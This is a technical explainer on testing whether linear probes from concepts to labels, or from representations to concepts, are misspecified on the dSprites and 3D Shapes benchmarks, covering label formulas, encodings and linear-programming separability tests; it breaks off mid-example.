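# Testing whether linear probes on ground-truth concepts are misspecified, using dSprites and 3D Shapes

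## Linear probes, concepts and what it means for a probe to be misspecified

A linear probe is a linear model fitted to predict one quantity from others. The inputs stay fixed, and the probe learns only a set of weights and a constant. The inputs are often activations inside a neural network, but they can be anything with numerical values, including known facts about a picture. Probes take little compute to fit and are easy to interpret, but a linear model can be badly suited to the task, as a small example shows.

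Suppose each picture in a computer-generated dataset shows one shape and has two yes-or-no properties, whether the shape is small (c₁) and whether it is on the left (c₂). The label y is 1 when exactly one of these properties holds (exclusive-or). A linear classifier computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and predicts 1 when the total is positive. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b classifies all four combinations of c₁ and c₂ correctly, but some choices classify three correctly. If the four combinations are equally common, the best possible accuracy for a linear classifier is therefore 75%. Ordinary logistic regression does worse because its best fit sets both weights to zero and gives every picture a probability of one half.

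The researcher knows both concepts perfectly, and a table with four entries predicts the label from them without error, so the low score comes entirely from the choice of model. This is hard to establish on real data, where the true concepts and the true formula for the label are usually unknown. Both are known for benchmarks of generated images, such as dSprites and 3D Shapes, so researchers can use these to test whether a linear probe is the right model.

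### Two places for a linear map

Five quantities matter in these tests, and they form a chain:

generative factors → image → representation → concepts → label

The generative factors are the image generator's settings, such as shape, scale and position. The representation is the list of activations that a neural network computes from the image. A concept is a property that a person would recognise and name. *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines factors as what the environment used to produce the data, and concepts as the variation that a human annotator perceives and labels. On a generated benchmark the two differ little, because a short script can compute the concepts directly from the factors ("scale is in the lower half of its range") and then compute the label from the concepts. The network can't do this because it receives only the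 image.

Researchers fit linear maps at two points in this chain. The concept-to-label map predicts y from the true concepts, as in the exclusive-or case. The representation-to-concept map predicts c from a network's activations. The same software fits both, and people call both linear probes, but they have to meet different standards.

The label is a function of the concepts, so a linear concept-to-label map is fit for purpose if it reproduces the label on every combination of concept values. If no linear classifier can do this, one may still be useful when a rough prediction with readable weights is enough, but its weights don't describe how the label depends on the concepts.

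The map from representation to concept serves as a measuring instrument. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the standard form: take the activations h at one layer and fit softmax(Wh + b) to predict the class, leaving the network unchanged. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. Such a probe measures how easily a linear model can read the target, not how much information is present. A later layer computes its values from an earlier one, so it cannot hold more information about the image, but a linear probe can still perform better on it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's validation error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer they probed, because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear model can use.

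If a small neural network can predict a concept from the activations but a linear probe cannot, the linear probe has the wrong form for predicting that concept. Its poor fit still correctly shows that the concept is not linearly readable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the representation lacks the concept.

A good fit also needs careful interpretation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) study the closely related map from a representation to the generative factors. They argue that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a representation is linear. It is not sufficient because a linear model can read almost any smooth quantity from a wide enough set of random, untrained non-linear features. It is not necessary because a network can pack many features into overlapping directions, which is called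 superposition, and a linear probe can then fail even though the representation is linear in its factors. For this map, whether a linear probe is fit for purpose therefore depends on the claim. It can support the claim that a linear model can read a factor from a given representation, but not, by itself, the claim that the network organises its activations along that factor.

### Concept bottleneck models

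A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where the encoder g turns an image x into concept values and the head f turns those values into a label. One of their examples grades arthritis in knee x-rays using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If the model wrongly reports a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value, and the head then predicts the grade from the corrected concepts.

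Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to match the true concepts, and the head separately learns to predict y from the true concepts c. In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way, but the head then learns from the encoder's output g(x). In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

λ × (concept loss of g(x) against c) + (label loss of f(g(x)) against y),

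where λ sets the weight on getting the concepts right. At λ = 0 the concepts drop out and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network.

Each scheme has a drawback. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that independent training creates a mismatch, because the head is trained on true concepts but receives predicted, possibly noisy ones at test time. Sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training lets the label loss reshape the concepts, which tends to raise accuracy but can lead to leakage, where a learned concept carries information that the true concept does not. On a task of classifying 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues measured label errors of 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for a standard network with no concepts.

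The head can be linear or nonlinear. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the birds and a three-layer network for the x-rays. When the head is linear and trained independently, it is the concept-to-label probe from the opening case. If the label were an exclusive-or of two concepts, a linear head could not fit it even with a perfect encoder. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) train a separate head on the ground-truth concepts and use its accuracy, the reference accuracy, to measure how far the head's form falls short of the true relation between concepts and label.

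Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the bird concepts from the standard network. The probes had an average concept error of 9.3%, against 3.4% for the independently trained bottleneck. The gap shows that the concepts are harder to read linearly from a network that wasn't trained to predict them. It doesn't show whether the standard network discarded the concepts or stored them non-linearly.

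### The statistical meaning of "misspecified"

Statisticians have a precise term for a model of the wrong form. Let H be the set of all the conditional distributions p(y | x; θ) that a model can produce as its parameters θ vary, and let q(y | x) be the true conditional distribution of the target given the input. The model class is misspecified when

q ∉ H,

that is, when no setting of the parameters gives the truth. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, who use this definition, stress that unlimited data does not help: the fit settles on the best member of H, and the best member is still wrong. They illustrate the danger with a road that splits in two. A model that can only predict a single bell curve puts its centre between the two branches and steers the car off the road. The logistic fit to exclusive-or is a tamer version of this,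 since its constant answer of one half is wrong for every picture.

Logistic regression never outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so strictly speaking it is misspecified for any deterministic label, even the trivial y = c₁. But if some linear classifier labels every concept combination correctly, logistic regression can get arbitrarily close to the correct probabilities as its weights grow. For deterministic labels, the useful criterion is therefore linear separability. A linear probe is well specified if some linear classifier predicts the label correctly on every concept combination under consideration, and misspecified otherwise.

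The words "under consideration" matter because changing the mix of inputs can change the fit. In *Models as Approximations* (2016), Buja, Berk and colleagues call a fitted quantity, such as a slope, well specified if its value stays the same whatever the distribution of the inputs. Otherwise it is a compromise that depends on how the inputs were distributed in the data. The table shows an extreme example, exclusive-or. It lists the values that a least-squares line fits to the label, first with all four input combinations equally common and then with one missing from the data.

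| c₁ | c₂ | Label | Fit on all four | Fit without (1, 1) | Fit without (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 (unseen) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 (unseen) | 0 |

Both slopes are 0 when the data include all four combinations. Leaving out either (1, 1) or (0, 0) makes the fit perfect, but both slopes are +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Two researchers with slightly different collections of pictures could each report a perfect linear probe and disagree about whether being small makes the label more or less likely. Neither would discover the problem until they encountered the combination missing from their pictures. A test for misspecification therefore has to state which combinations it covers.

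Buja and colleagues accept that an analyst may keep a misspecified model because it is easy to interpret. Kato and colleagues say that every model of real data is misspecified to some degree. Generated benchmarks are an exception. When the label is a function of k binary concepts, a lookup table with 2^k entries can represent that function exactly, so there is always a correct model to compare the linear one against.

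### What generated images offer, and what they leave out

dSprites contains black-and-white pictures of a single square, ellipse or heart. As Kazhdan and colleagues describe it, the generator ran through every combination of 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, which makes 737,280 images. 3D Shapes does the same with coloured objects in a simple room. A full grid removes the problem of missing combinations. If "small" means the lower three scales and "left" means half of the horizontal positions, each of the four combinations in the opening case has 184,320 pictures, and none is absent unless someone takes it out.

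The experimenter also controls the label. Parisini and colleagues kept the pictures and concepts of both benchmarks but added non-linear terms to the label's formula, so that a linear head could no longer solve the task. They could not run the same comparison on their two natural image collections, one of birds and one of skin lesions, because a linear head on the annotated concepts already predicted those labels almost perfectly. This is a reason not to assume that linear heads usually fail, though the result may be partly due to how researchers prepare the bird data. The original annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species so that, for example, if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is annotated as having them. Every bird of a species then has identical concepts, which makes the head's task much easier than it would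 be with the original annotations.

Generated benchmarks have no such noise, so they are useful for isolating one cause but don't show how often it matters in practice. Their scenes hold one object and no clutter. Kutluozen and colleagues built a new benchmark partly because existing ones lack multi-object scenes and a second visual style with the same underlying layout. They add that open scenes with no specified list of factors remain untested. In such scenes, a concept that nobody listed may drive the label, which happens on dSprites only if an experimenter deliberately removes a concept.

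### Four explanations of a low score

A low probe score has at least four possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The model class may be wrong, as when a linear probe is fit to an exclusive-or. In that case, more data and longer training don't improve the score, but a more flexible model with the same inputs does.

The concept set may be incomplete. Two pictures can then match on every listed concept but have different labels, and no model of those concepts can classify both correctly. In the opening case without c₂, even a lookup table on c₁ reaches only 50% accuracy. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy. It has no information about whether the cancer has spread elsewhere, although the right treatment depends on it. They also warn that an incomplete concept set and a misspecified head look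 alike from outside the model. On dSprites, a reader could not tell the two problems apart from accuracy alone: a multilayer head with only three of the five concepts reached 0.749, and a linear head with all five concepts but a more non-linear label reached 0.807.

The fitting may have failed even though a good linear model exists. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a softmax probe is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. But with too many features and too few examples, a probe fits noise and does badly on new data. A penalty on large weights can also lower the score. When Kutluozen and colleagues probed an untrained vision network for object positions, the probe explained 33% of the variance under a fixed penalty and 66% on the same features once they chose the penalty by cross-validation.

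Lastly, the probe's input may lack the information. This is the same fault as an incomplete concept set, but it occurs earlier, in the map from representation to concept. A network trained to recognise a shape wherever it appears could discard the shape's position, and then no probe, linear or not, could recover "on the left" from its later layers. Listing more concepts would not help, so the researcher would have to probe an earlier layer or a different network. The researcher also cannot tell from a linear probe's low score alone whether the position is missing or encoded non-linearly.

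## Turning dSprites and 3D Shapes into concepts and labels

Both benchmarks pair each picture with a row of factor values. Before testing a linear probe, a researcher has to choose which properties count as concepts and which function of those concepts is the label. These choices determine how common each concept is and how many classes the label has. On dSprites, they also determine whether the concept is visible in the picture.

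### The factor grids

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists six factors, but colour is always white, so the other five account for all 737,280 pictures. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) varies all six of its factors, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues also use a third benchmark with known factors, MPI3D-realistic, but the concepts and labels described here are for the first two.

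In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) turned each factor into one yes-or-no concept by choosing a threshold. They did this to create tasks for measuring how much a learned concept reveals about the others. Parisini and colleagues later reused those tasks. The table gives the thresholds, with each factor's values numbered from 0. The last column is the share of the full grid on which the concept equals 1.

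| Dataset | Factor | Values | Concept equals 1 when | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 3 | c₁: square or ellipse, not heart | 2/3 |
| | Scale | 6 | c₂: number below 3 | 1/2 |
| | Orientation | 40 | c₃: number below 20 | 1/2 |
| | Horizontal position | 32 | c₄: number below 16 | 1/2 |
| | Vertical position | 32 | c₅: number below 16 | 1/2 |
| 3D Shapes | Floor hue | 10 | c₁: number below 5 | 1/2 |
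| | Wall hue | 10 | c₂: number below 5 | 1/2 |
| | Object hue | 10 | c₃: number below 5 | 1/2 |
| | Scale | 8 | c₄: number below 4 | 1/2 |
| | Shape | 4 | c₅: number below 2 | 1/2 |
| | Orientation | 15 | c₆: number below 7 | 7/15 |

The share in the last row is 7/15 because c₆ holds only for the seven negative viewing angles out of 15. The angles run from −30 to 30 degrees, and the middle one, number 7 counting from 0, is 0 degrees.

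### What the thresholds discard

The five binary concepts divide the 737,280 dSprites pictures into 32 groups. Each group contains 30,720 pictures if c₁ = 1 and 15,360 if c₁ = 0. A model that receives only the concepts treats all the pictures in a group as identical, so it cannot distinguish a square from an ellipse, or the smallest scale from the third smallest. If the label were "the shape is an ellipse", these five concepts would be an incomplete concept set, even though there is one concept for every factor that varies. The thresholds can also give similar pictures different concept values. Two sprites at horizontal positions 15 and 16 are one grid step apart but have opposite values of c₄.

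The thresholds also set the baseline accuracy for each concept. Always answering "yes" is right 67% of the time for the dSprites shape concept and 50% of the time for the other four. A probe with 70% accuracy is therefore only 3 points above the baseline for shape, but 20 points above it for scale.

These shares hold for the full grid, but experiments often use part of it. For their dSprites(0) version, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues keep only every other value of scale, orientation and the two positions. This should leave 3 × 3 × 20 × 16 × 16 = 46,080 pictures. They report about 32,000, which is close to 70% of that number and may be the size of a training set. Orientation and position stay balanced, but scale has only three values left. If the threshold stays where it was, "small" holds for two thirds of the pictures when the remaining scales are numbers 0, 2 and 4, and for one third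 when they are 1, 3 and 5. Counting concept frequencies in the actual sample is therefore safer than taking them from the full grid.

In dSprites(0), the factors are independent. Each higher number adds a correlation between one more pair of factors. In dSprites(1), each shape appears with only a random half of the scales, and dSprites(2) adds a similar restriction between scale and orientation. These restrictions can leave some concept combinations rare or absent, so a finding on dSprites(0) may not carry over to dSprites(4).

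### The original labels

The dSprites label has eight classes, numbered 0 to 7. The numbers are only names, so class 6 is not "more" than class 3. As Parisini and colleagues print it, the label is

y = c₁(2c₂ + c₃) + (1 − c₁)(4 + 2c₄ + c₅).

The shape concept decides which part of the formula applies. For squares and ellipses, scale and orientation choose one of classes 0 to 3. For hearts, the two positions choose one of classes 4 to 7. The formula in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues is slightly different:

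y = c₁(2c₂ + c₄) + (1 − c₁)(4 + 2c₃ + c₅).

Here orientation and horizontal position are swapped. Scale and horizontal position determine the class of squares and ellipses, while orientation and vertical position determine the class of hearts.

For example, one picture shows an ellipse with scale number 1, orientation number 25, horizontal position 4 and vertical position 20. The shape is an ellipse, so c₁ = 1. The scale number is below 3, so c₂ = 1. The orientation number is at least 20, so c₃ = 0. The positions give c₄ = 1 and c₅ = 0. The first formula gives 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The table repeats the calculation for a heart with the same scale, orientation and position.

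| Picture | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅ | Label in Parisini and colleagues | Label in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Heart | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 6 | 4 |

One result suggests that Parisini and colleagues used the formula they print. When they removed c₄ and c₅ to test incomplete concept sets, their multilayer head reached an accuracy of 0.749. Under the printed formula, the remaining concepts determine the class of every square and ellipse but leave four equally likely classes for each heart, so the best possible accuracy is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75%. Under the other formula, every picture would have two equally likely classes, and the best possible accuracy would be 50%.

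The difference hardly matters for a probe that predicts the label from the true concepts. On the full grid, c₃ and c₄ are independent and each holds for half of the pictures, so swapping them only renames two columns of the same problem. The difference matters much more for a network that takes the pictures as input, because the orientation of a square or an ellipse is hard to see.

The 3D Shapes label has twelve classes:

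y = (1 − c₅)(2c₁ + c₂) + c₅(4 + 4c₃ + 2c₄ + c₆).

Shape again determines which concepts affect the class. For shapes 2 and 3, the floor and wall hues determine the class, from 0 to 3. For shapes 0 and 1, the object's hue, its scale and the viewing angle determine the class, from 4 to 11. A picture with concepts (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) has c₅ = 0 and belongs to class 2. Changing only c₅ to 1 moves it to class 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 9.

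The classes differ in size in both datasets. On the full dSprites grid, classes 0 to 3 each contain one sixth of the pictures and classes 4 to 7 each contain one twelfth. On 3D Shapes, classes 0 to 3 have 60,000 pictures each, and the other eight have either 28,000 or 32,000 each. Both formulas are non-linear because they multiply concepts together, but a linear classifier may still choose the right class every time.

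### TabularToy, a task without pictures

Both papers also use a smaller task called TabularToy. A program draws three numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃ from a normal distribution with mean zero, in which every pair has correlation δ. Each concept records whether one of the numbers is positive, and the label is 1 when at least two of the three concepts are true. A model has to recover the concepts from seven values computed from z₁, z₂ and z₃ with trigonometric functions.

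Each concept holds half the time whatever δ is, but δ changes how common each combination of concepts is. At δ = 0, all eight combinations are equally common, so the all-positive and all-negative combinations together make up 25% of the data. Their share rises to about 37% at δ = 0.25 and 65% at δ = 0.75, the two settings that Parisini and colleagues use. All eight combinations remain possible, so the correlation changes how much each one counts towards the accuracy but not which labels a linear classifier can fit.

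### Encoding the factors as numbers

Some probes predict the factors themselves instead of the thresholded concepts. The researcher then has to write each factor as one or more numbers, and the choice affects what a linear probe can fit. Kutluozen and colleagues compare three encodings:

- In their ordinal encoding, each factor is its position in the list of values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- In their main encoding, they do the same for ordered factors such as scale and position, replace each cyclic factor with a sine and a cosine, and leave shape out. This gives five target columns on dSprites and eight on 3D Shapes.
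- Their third encoding adds one-hot columns for shape to the main one. There is one column per shape, equal to 1 for that shape and 0 otherwise.

A scaled index works well for scale and position, whose values are ordered and evenly spaced, but poorly for shape. On dSprites it would code a square as 0, an ellipse as 0.5 and a heart as 1, which wrongly treats the ellipse as halfway between the other two. Renumbering the shapes could then change the probe's score, even with the same images and network. One-hot columns avoid this problem because the score doesn't depend on how the shapes are numbered.

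Hue is circular, running from red through green and blue back to red, so hues of 0.02 and 0.98 are almost the same colour. If a network's activations change smoothly with colour, they are almost the same for both hues, and a linear probe predicts nearly the same value for both even though the targets differ by 0.96.

A simple case shows the cost. Suppose a representation stores hue h perfectly, as the point (cos 2πh, sin 2πh) on a circle, and all hues are equally common. The best linear prediction of h is

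½ − (1/π) sin 2πh,

which explains 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance in h. At both ends of the range it predicts 0.5, so it answers "cyan" for red. If the target is instead the sine and cosine of 2πh, a linear probe can recover it without error. Extra activations that vary faster with colour could help a probe follow the jump from 1 to 0 more closely, but they could not remove the mismatch at red itself.

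Kutluozen and colleagues saw this bend when they probed DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, on pictures of cartoon faces. When they plotted predicted against true skin hue, the points bent away at both ends. The correlation was 0.93, compared with at least 0.97 for skin saturation and brightness, which don't wrap around.

The thresholded hue concepts on 3D Shapes largely avoid the problem. "Hue number below 5" covers half of the colour wheel, which a straight line can separate from the other half. If a representation stores hue as a circle, a linear probe can therefore predict this concept perfectly, even though a linear probe for the scaled hue fails.

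The sine and cosine for hue need the correct period. Burgess and Kim describe the hues as ten values "linearly spaced in [0, 1]". If the values include both ends, the first and last colours are the same red and the period is nine steps. If they stop at 0.9, the period is ten steps. A researcher can check the stored values to see which is right. Orientation in 3D Shapes doesn't need a sine and cosine because it never completes a full turn. Tonnaer's *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations* treats it as continuous but not cyclic.

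### Orientation in dSprites

Orientation θ in dSprites does complete a full turn, which suggests encoding it as a sine and cosine, but only the heart shows θ unambiguously. A perfectly drawn square looks the same after turning by 90 degrees, and an ellipse looks the same after turning by 180.

This limits every probe, linear or not. When several angles fit a picture equally well, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their targets. For an ellipse, the sines of θ and θ + 180° cancel, as do the cosines, so the best prediction is zero. The same holds for the four possible angles of a square. Zero is also the overall average, so no probe can explain any of the variance for squares and ellipses, even if it explains all of it for hearts. Since hearts are one third of the pictures, R² for the sine and cosine cannot exceed about 1/3.

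The limit depends on the encoding. If the target is the scaled index, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.44, because knowing that an ellipse has one of two angles still narrows the answer a little. In the main encoding of Kutluozen and colleagues, two of the five dSprites columns are the sine and cosine of orientation. Even if a probe recovers scale and position perfectly, its plain average R² over the five columns cannot exceed (3 + 2/3)/5, or about 0.73, so a score of 0.7 would be close to the best possible.

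The concept c₃ has the same problem, because turning a square or an ellipse by 180 degrees moves it across the threshold without changing the picture. A network can only guess c₃ for those shapes, which limits its accuracy to about 67% overall. The label in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues uses orientation only for hearts, so the pictures still determine the label. The version in Parisini and colleagues uses orientation only for squares and ellipses, where it is hidden. In the ideal case, a network that predicts from the picture can then get at most 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 67% of the labels right, while a probe on the true concepts has no such limit. Some of the gap between their accuracies would therefore come from the pictures rather than from the form of the head.

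No two of the stored angles are exactly a half turn or a quarter turn apart. The demonstration notebook in Google's *dSprites* (2017) lists 40 angles from 0 to 2π, including both ends, which makes 39 steps of about 9.2 degrees. A half turn is 19.5 steps and a quarter turn is 9.75. After a half turn, an ellipse is therefore about 4.6 degrees from the nearest stored angle, and after a quarter turn, a square is about 2.3 degrees from it. Matthey and colleagues say they chose the factor values so that all the pictures would differ.

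In principle, a flexible model could beat the one-third limit by measuring small tilts very precisely. It would have to learn an awkward rule, because c₃ switches between 1 and 0 about every 4.6 degrees of visible tilt for both squares and ellipses. A tilt that small changes few pixels in a 64 × 64 black-and-white picture, so the ideal limits are probably a good guide for most probes.

Including both ends of the range also gives one orientation two different labels. Angles 0 and 2π are the same orientation, but they are numbered 0 and 39, so c₃ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. This affects 18,432 pairs of pictures, or 5% of the dataset, including hearts. The two pictures in each pair should be identical, which seems to contradict the claim that every picture is unique, unless rounding in the drawing program makes them differ. If they are identical, no model can exceed 97.5% accuracy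 on c₃, even for hearts.

Keeping only the even-numbered or only the odd-numbered angles removes one member of each such pair but leaves the lookalikes. Each ellipse still has a lookalike on the other side of the threshold that appears rotated by only about 4.6 degrees. Squares fall into groups of four orientations that look the same to within about 7 degrees, with two on each side of the threshold. The 20,000 dSprites pictures that Kutluozen and colleagues sample are spread evenly over all 40 angles, so they include both the lookalikes and the repeated endpoint.

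A researcher testing whether a representation contains orientation can avoid most of this by using only hearts. Another option is to use a separate probe for each shape, with the sine and cosine of 4θ as the target for squares and of 2θ for ellipses. Pictures that look alike then have nearly the same target.

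## Checking exactly whether a label is linearly separable in the concepts

"Linear" can refer to several properties of a label, so Parisini and colleagues are consistent when they call the dSprites and 3D Shapes tasks non-linear and report that a linear classifier reaches essentially perfect accuracy on them. They are also consistent when they call the TabularToy label, a majority vote of three concepts, a linear function of the concepts, even though no choice of weights and bias makes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + b equal to it.

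### Three meanings of "linear"

An affine function of the concepts is a weighted sum plus a constant, w·c + b. It can be related to a label in three ways:

- The label is an affine function of the concepts, so y = w·c + b on every concept combination.
- A threshold or an argmax of affine functions gives the label. With two classes, y = 1 exactly when w·c + b > 0. With more classes, each class m has its own score s_m(c) = w_m·c + b_m, and the label is the class with the highest score (the argmax).
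- The log-odds are affine, so log(p / (1 − p)) = w·c + b, where p is the probability that y = 1 given the concepts. Logistic regression assumes this.

Few yes-or-no labels have the first property. If two concepts both had non-zero weights, their four combinations would give at least three different values of w·c + b, but the label has only two. The only affine labels are therefore the two constants, the individual concepts, and their negations.

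The second property is linear separability. Many more labels have it than have the first property, and R² does not reliably predict which ones do. The table gives the R² of the best least-squares fit and the best accuracy of any linear classifier when the concepts are independent and each is true half the time.

| Label | R² of the best linear fit | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | 100% |
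| c₁ and c₂ | 2/3 | 100% |
| At least two of c₁, c₂, c₃ (majority) | 3/4 | 100% |
| c₁, except that the label is 0 whenever c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₅ are all equal | 7/9 | 97% |
| Exactly one of c₁, c₂ (exclusive-or) | 0 | 75% |

For "c₁ and c₂", the least-squares fit is −¼ + ½c₁ + ½c₂, which gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 where the true labels are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Every value is off by 0.25, so the fit leaves a third of the variance unexplained, but a cut at 0.5 classifies all four combinations correctly. The fourth label has a higher R² than "and" or majority, although no linear classifier can classify it perfectly. It equals c₁ on 30 of the 32 combinations, and a linear classifier can get one of the two exceptions right without losing any of the others, but not both.

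The same difference appears with the dSprites label. Under the formula that Parisini and colleagues print, a least-squares fit to the class number, from 0 to 7, explains 88% of its variance on the full grid. A classifier with a separate score for each class can still classify every case correctly, as proved below.

The third property fails for every deterministic label, so it matters only when labels are noisy. Suppose y is "c₁ and c₂" but a random 10% of labels are flipped. The true probability of y = 1 is then 90% when both concepts are present and 10% otherwise. The best logistic fit gives about 81% when both are present, 19% when only one is, and 1% when neither is. It still predicts the more likely class for every combination, but all four probabilities are off by about 9 points. The fit is therefore acceptable to a researcher who needs only the class, but not to one who needs calibrated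 probabilities.

### The linear program

A linear program can test exactly whether a label is linearly separable in the concepts, using the list of concept combinations and no images. In a linear program, the unknowns must satisfy linear inequalities, and standard software can find a solution or establish that none exists. The test has four steps.

1. List every concept combination under consideration with its label.
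2. Check that no combination appears with two different labels. If one does, the concept set is incomplete.
3. Give each class m an unknown weight for every concept and an unknown constant. For each combination c with label y, and for every other class m, require s_y(c) − s_m(c) ≥ 1.
4. Ask the solver whether any weights and constants satisfy all the inequalities.

The inequalities in the third step are linear because the concept values are known and only the weights and constants are unknown. Requiring a margin of 1 does not rule out any linearly separable label. If a classifier gives the correct class a higher score on every combination, its smallest margin is positive because there are finitely many margins, and multiplying all the weights and constants by a large enough number raises that margin to at least 1. Requiring only s_y(c) − s_m(c) ≥ 0 would not test separability, because setting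 all the weights and constants to zero would satisfy it for any label.

The original dSprites label has eight classes and five concepts. Each class needs five weights and a constant, which makes 8 × 6 = 48 unknowns. Each of the 32 combinations of concept values produces one inequality for each of the seven wrong classes, which makes 32 × 7 = 224 inequalities. The 3D Shapes label has twelve classes and six concepts, so there are 12 × 7 = 84 unknowns and 64 × 11 = 704 inequalities. Both problems are small for a linear programming solver. The number of pictures doesn't affect their size, because pictures with the same concept values produce the same inequalities.

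If some combinations are absent from a dataset, the researcher leaves out their inequalities. Any solution to the full set of inequalities also satisfies the remaining ones, so a label that is separable on all the combinations is also separable on any subset of them. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, exclusive-or is separable on any three of its four combinations but not on all four.

According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Pattern Separation via Mathematical Programming*, the method dates back to at least 1965, when Olvi Mangasarian used linear programs to construct planes that separate two sets of points. Bennett and Bredensteiner describe a version for three or more classes that also solves a single linear program.

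Training a probe until it makes no errors also proves that a label is separable, but if the probe keeps making errors, the label may still be separable. For example, the perceptron, an early linear classifier, adjusts its weights each time it makes a mistake. If the label is separable, the perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the mistakes stop after a finite number of adjustments. If it isn't, the mistakes never stop, so someone who ends training after a million adjustments can't tell whether the perceptron needed more time or the label isn't separable. A linear program can determine which is true. *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1968), relates the perceptron and its convergence theorem to other learning procedures.

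Most solvers use rounded arithmetic, so their results need a separate check. If the solver finds weights, the researcher can check them by converting them to fractions and calculating the score for every combination. If it finds that no weights exist, the researcher needs a different kind of proof.

### Proving that no linear classifier exists

The simplest proof of failure consists of four concept combinations. Suppose a and a′ belong to class A, b and b′ belong to class B, and

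a + a′ = b + b′,

where the sums are taken concept by concept. Then no linear classifier gets all four right.

To see why, let d(c) be the score for class A minus the score for class B. The difference of two affine functions is affine, so d(c) = w·c + t for some w and t. A correct classifier needs d(a) and d(a′) to be positive, and d(b) and d(b′) to be negative. But

d(a) + d(a′) = w·(a + a′) + 2t = w·(b + b′) + 2t = d(b) + d(b′).

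The left side would be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible.

Exclusive-or assigns label 1 to the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0), and label 0 to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs add up to (1, 1), so exclusive-or is not linearly separable. On the unit square, each pair lies at opposite ends of a diagonal. The two diagonals cross in the middle, so no straight line can separate them.

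A label that depends on more than two concepts can also contain an exclusive-or. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) states that fixing some inputs of a linearly separable function leaves a separable function. This is because the contribution of the fixed inputs becomes part of the linear classifier's constant. A quick check for non-separability is therefore to fix all but two concepts, in every possible way, and see whether the label ever becomes the exclusive-or of the remaining two or its negation.

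A label can pass that check and still not be linearly separable. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz give the example "(c₁ and c₂) or (c₃ and c₄)" in *Characterization of Threshold Functions*. Making a concept true never changes this label from 1 to 0, so it contains no exclusive-or. But (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have label 1, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) have label 0, and both pairs add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), so no linear classifier can get all four right. The best one gets 15 of the 16 combinations right, and a researcher looking only at accuracy could easily blame the 6% error on poor training.

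Researchers in the 1960s, who called separable labels threshold functions, worked out when equal sums must exist. *Sufficient Conditions for Switching Functions to Be Threshold Ones and Their Applications* (Tagawa, 1975) states the theorem, which Elgot and Chow proved independently. A yes-or-no label is separable if and only if, for every k, no k combinations with label 1 have the same sum as k combinations with label 0, even when combinations can be repeated. Tagawa also cites Muroga's result that checking pairs is enough when there are at most eight inputs. Pairs are not enough with nine inputs, where Freixas and colleagues report a function for which equal sums need at least four combinations on each side.

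The five concepts of dSprites and the six of 3D Shapes are within Muroga's limit, so a search over pairs is a complete test for a yes-or-no label defined on every combination, but not if some combinations are missing. Suppose a dataset has three concepts, the label is 1 when exactly two are true and 0 when none or all are true, and no picture has exactly one true concept. No two combinations with label 1 have the same sum as two with label 0, so the search finds nothing. However, the label isn't linearly separable, because the three combinations with label 1 add up to (2, 2, 2), and so do (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which all have label 0.

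A proof of failure for the general case comes from linear-programming duality. Farkas' lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction. For exclusive-or, the four inequalities on the score difference d(c) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + t are

w₂ + t ≥ 1, w₁ + t ≥ 1, −t ≥ 1 and −w₁ − w₂ − t ≥ 1.

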